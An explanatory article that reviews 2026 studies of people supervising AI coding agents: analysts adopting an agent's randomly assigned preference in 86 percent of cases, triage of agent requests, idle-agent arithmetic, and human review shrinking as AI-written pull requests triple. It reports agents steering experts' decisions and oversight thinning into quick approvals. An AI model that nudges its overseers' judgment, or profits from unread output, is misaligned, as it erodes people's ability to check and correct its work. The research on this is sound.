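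An agent can influence a decision even when a person makes it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86 percent of cases, they chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favor. If there were two options each time, an agent with no influence would have matched their choice in about half of the cases. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts weren't necessarily wrong to agree. Someone directing ten agents would have even less time to form an independent view.

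### When every request sounds urgent

People who can't read everything depend on the agents to tell them what needs attention. One engineer compared the agents to small children who report minor and serious problems with the same urgency. One child announces, "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency", with as much concern as another who is bleeding from a cut finger.

Hochstein interprets this complaint using the "ten challenges" of cognitive systems engineering. He argues that the agents can't judge when to interrupt because they have no good model of the engineer's goals and situation. LookOut's 1999 rule partly allowed for this by requiring stronger evidence to act when the user was busy with something else.

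A better model of the engineer would solve only part of the problem, because an agent working on one task often can't see what the others are asking for. The most important question in its task may still matter less than everything else the engineer has been asked. Something has to compare the requests, and some Anthropic employees had another agent do it.

Suppose 20 requests are waiting, one of them is serious, and each takes three minutes to handle. If the engineer takes them in random order, the serious one waits an average of 28.5 minutes. A sorting agent that puts it first nine times out of ten, and last otherwise, reduces the average to 5.7 minutes. But one serious request in ten then waits 57 minutes, and an engineer who has come to trust the sorting might never reach the end of the list.

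Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes a similar arrangement for a developer working alone. Groth used to be the only connection between the agents, copying bug reports from one to another and trying to remember which one was changing which part of the code. Now one agent per project starts the others, hands out the work and reports back, but builds nothing itself. For a time, colored symbols showed which agents were stuck, which needed an answer and which had a change ready for approval. The agents made more changes to one app in two weeks than Groth had in five years, but Groth is still the bottleneck.

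### Whether idle agents matter

Hochstein points out that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, unlike an idle employee, who still draws a salary. The waiting matters only if somebody needs the result sooner.

In an invented example, each agent works for 12 minutes and then needs a person's attention before it can continue. The person deals with one agent at a time.

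| Agents | Attention per reply | Agents' time spent waiting | Replies per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 80% | 5 |
| 2 | 12 minutes | 50% | 5 |
| 5 | 6 minutes | 60% | 10 |

With five agents and 12 minutes per reply, the person is busy for the whole hour, yet the agents wait 80 percent of the time. Removing three agents reduces the waiting without losing any output, and gives the person fewer tasks to keep track of. Spending only six minutes on each reply also reduces the waiting, and it doubles the output, but the person has half as long to notice that something is wrong. A company that treats idle agents as waste may therefore encourage its staff to skim the agents' work.

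Agents also wait while people are in meetings. The median Anthropic employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown. Agents can't follow the decisions people make there unless somebody records them. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the study's description of work done in unlogged meetings and private messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged".

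### One unusual company

Anthropic makes the agents it studied, and one employee spoke of "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. The company also tripled in size within a year, which would have required more coordination even without agents. It published totals and charts but not the underlying data, so outsiders can't check them. Bot Mutiny relays doubts from outside researchers about the study's motives and framing, since Anthropic was expected to list its shares soon afterward. A figure like 424 hours can be read as an advertisement for how much the agents produce, as well as a warning that nobody can read that output.

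Other companies are at least reorganizing in a similar way. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around it. But they were Anthropic's customers, and their interviews can't show how closely anyone was reading the output.

### Review at a company that ordered a doubling

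*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on reading. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. The company supplied its records but took no part in the analysis.

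He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The researchers' main estimate is that developers' own use of AI increased their output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI.

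The total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
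| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. People reviewed about 211 of those, up from 89, but the number that no colleague had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The extra reviews were mostly quick approvals. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some reviewers may have read a change closely and found nothing wrong, but the steady number of commented reviews suggests that people had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading and gave the extra changes less scrutiny.

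Reviewers didn't approve AI-written changes more readily than others. When the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review. They received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first review. People spread their attention more thinly across all the code, both AI-written and human-written.

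*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations and found that AI-written pull requests typically had a human review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", fewer than 30 percent of pull requests had a human review. The figure for this group was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the paper's methods detected any AI-written pull requests, so agents probably widened a review gap that already existed.

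### Does directing many agents tire people out?

Groth quotes a developer who often has ten agents running and jumps between conversations all day. The developer estimates that they switch tasks about a hundred times as often as they did five years ago, and writes that "by the end of the day my brain is fried".

That is one person's impression, and the other evidence is indirect. In Anthropic's tester study, people stopped fewer of the dangerous commands after 50 or more permission prompts, but the study did not vary how many agents they supervised. At He and colleagues' company, the share of developers' activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent, and developers were active on about one more day a month, but long hours can be tiring regardless of the number of agents.

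Switching between tasks might also be tiring, even if the hours and the amount of reading stay the same. To test this, researchers could randomly give people one, three or ten agents that together produce the same amount of work, plant errors in the output, and compare how many errors people catch in the morning and in the late afternoon. If switching is the problem, people with ten agents should do worse, and a tool that groups related requests should help. The tool wouldn't help if the problem is the amount of reading, since people would still have just as much to read.

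### Whether quality held

The available measures show no sudden drop in quality. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote for people with code that those people wrote by hand in the same month and folder. They found no difference in how often the code was later deleted or reversed.

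This is reassuring about obvious faults, since people would probably soon reverse a change that broke the product. But they reverse only the changes they know are bad. If they read less of the code, they may find fewer of its faults, and the rate of reversals could stay flat while quality declined.

The comparison at Anthropic could also miss a general decline in quality. If people were checking everything less carefully, agent-written and handwritten code could both get worse, and the difference between them would still be zero. People may have written the hardest parts themselves, which would make the agents look better.

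Other results are less encouraging. He and his colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs, perhaps found with AI's help, or new ones that AI had introduced. The SWE-chat study, which scanned the code instead of counting reversals, found more security flaws when agents had written nearly all of it. Such flaws can stay in a program for years before anyone has a reason to remove them.

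Automatic reviewers may have caught some of what people missed. At He and colleagues' company, these reviewers covered nearly as large a share of pull requests at the end as people had at the start. But the researchers measured how many pull requests got an automatic review, not how many faults those reviews caught. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly after long use of AI, but that defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code could still have increased.

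None of these measures would detect drift. Developers at the company were each producing about twice as many new features. A feature that works but customers don't want would count as a success unless somebody removed it. Token Runner quotes Anthropic's own caution that "More code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact". An automatic reviewer could confirm every figure in the bus report without flagging that the report had become a case for closing the line.
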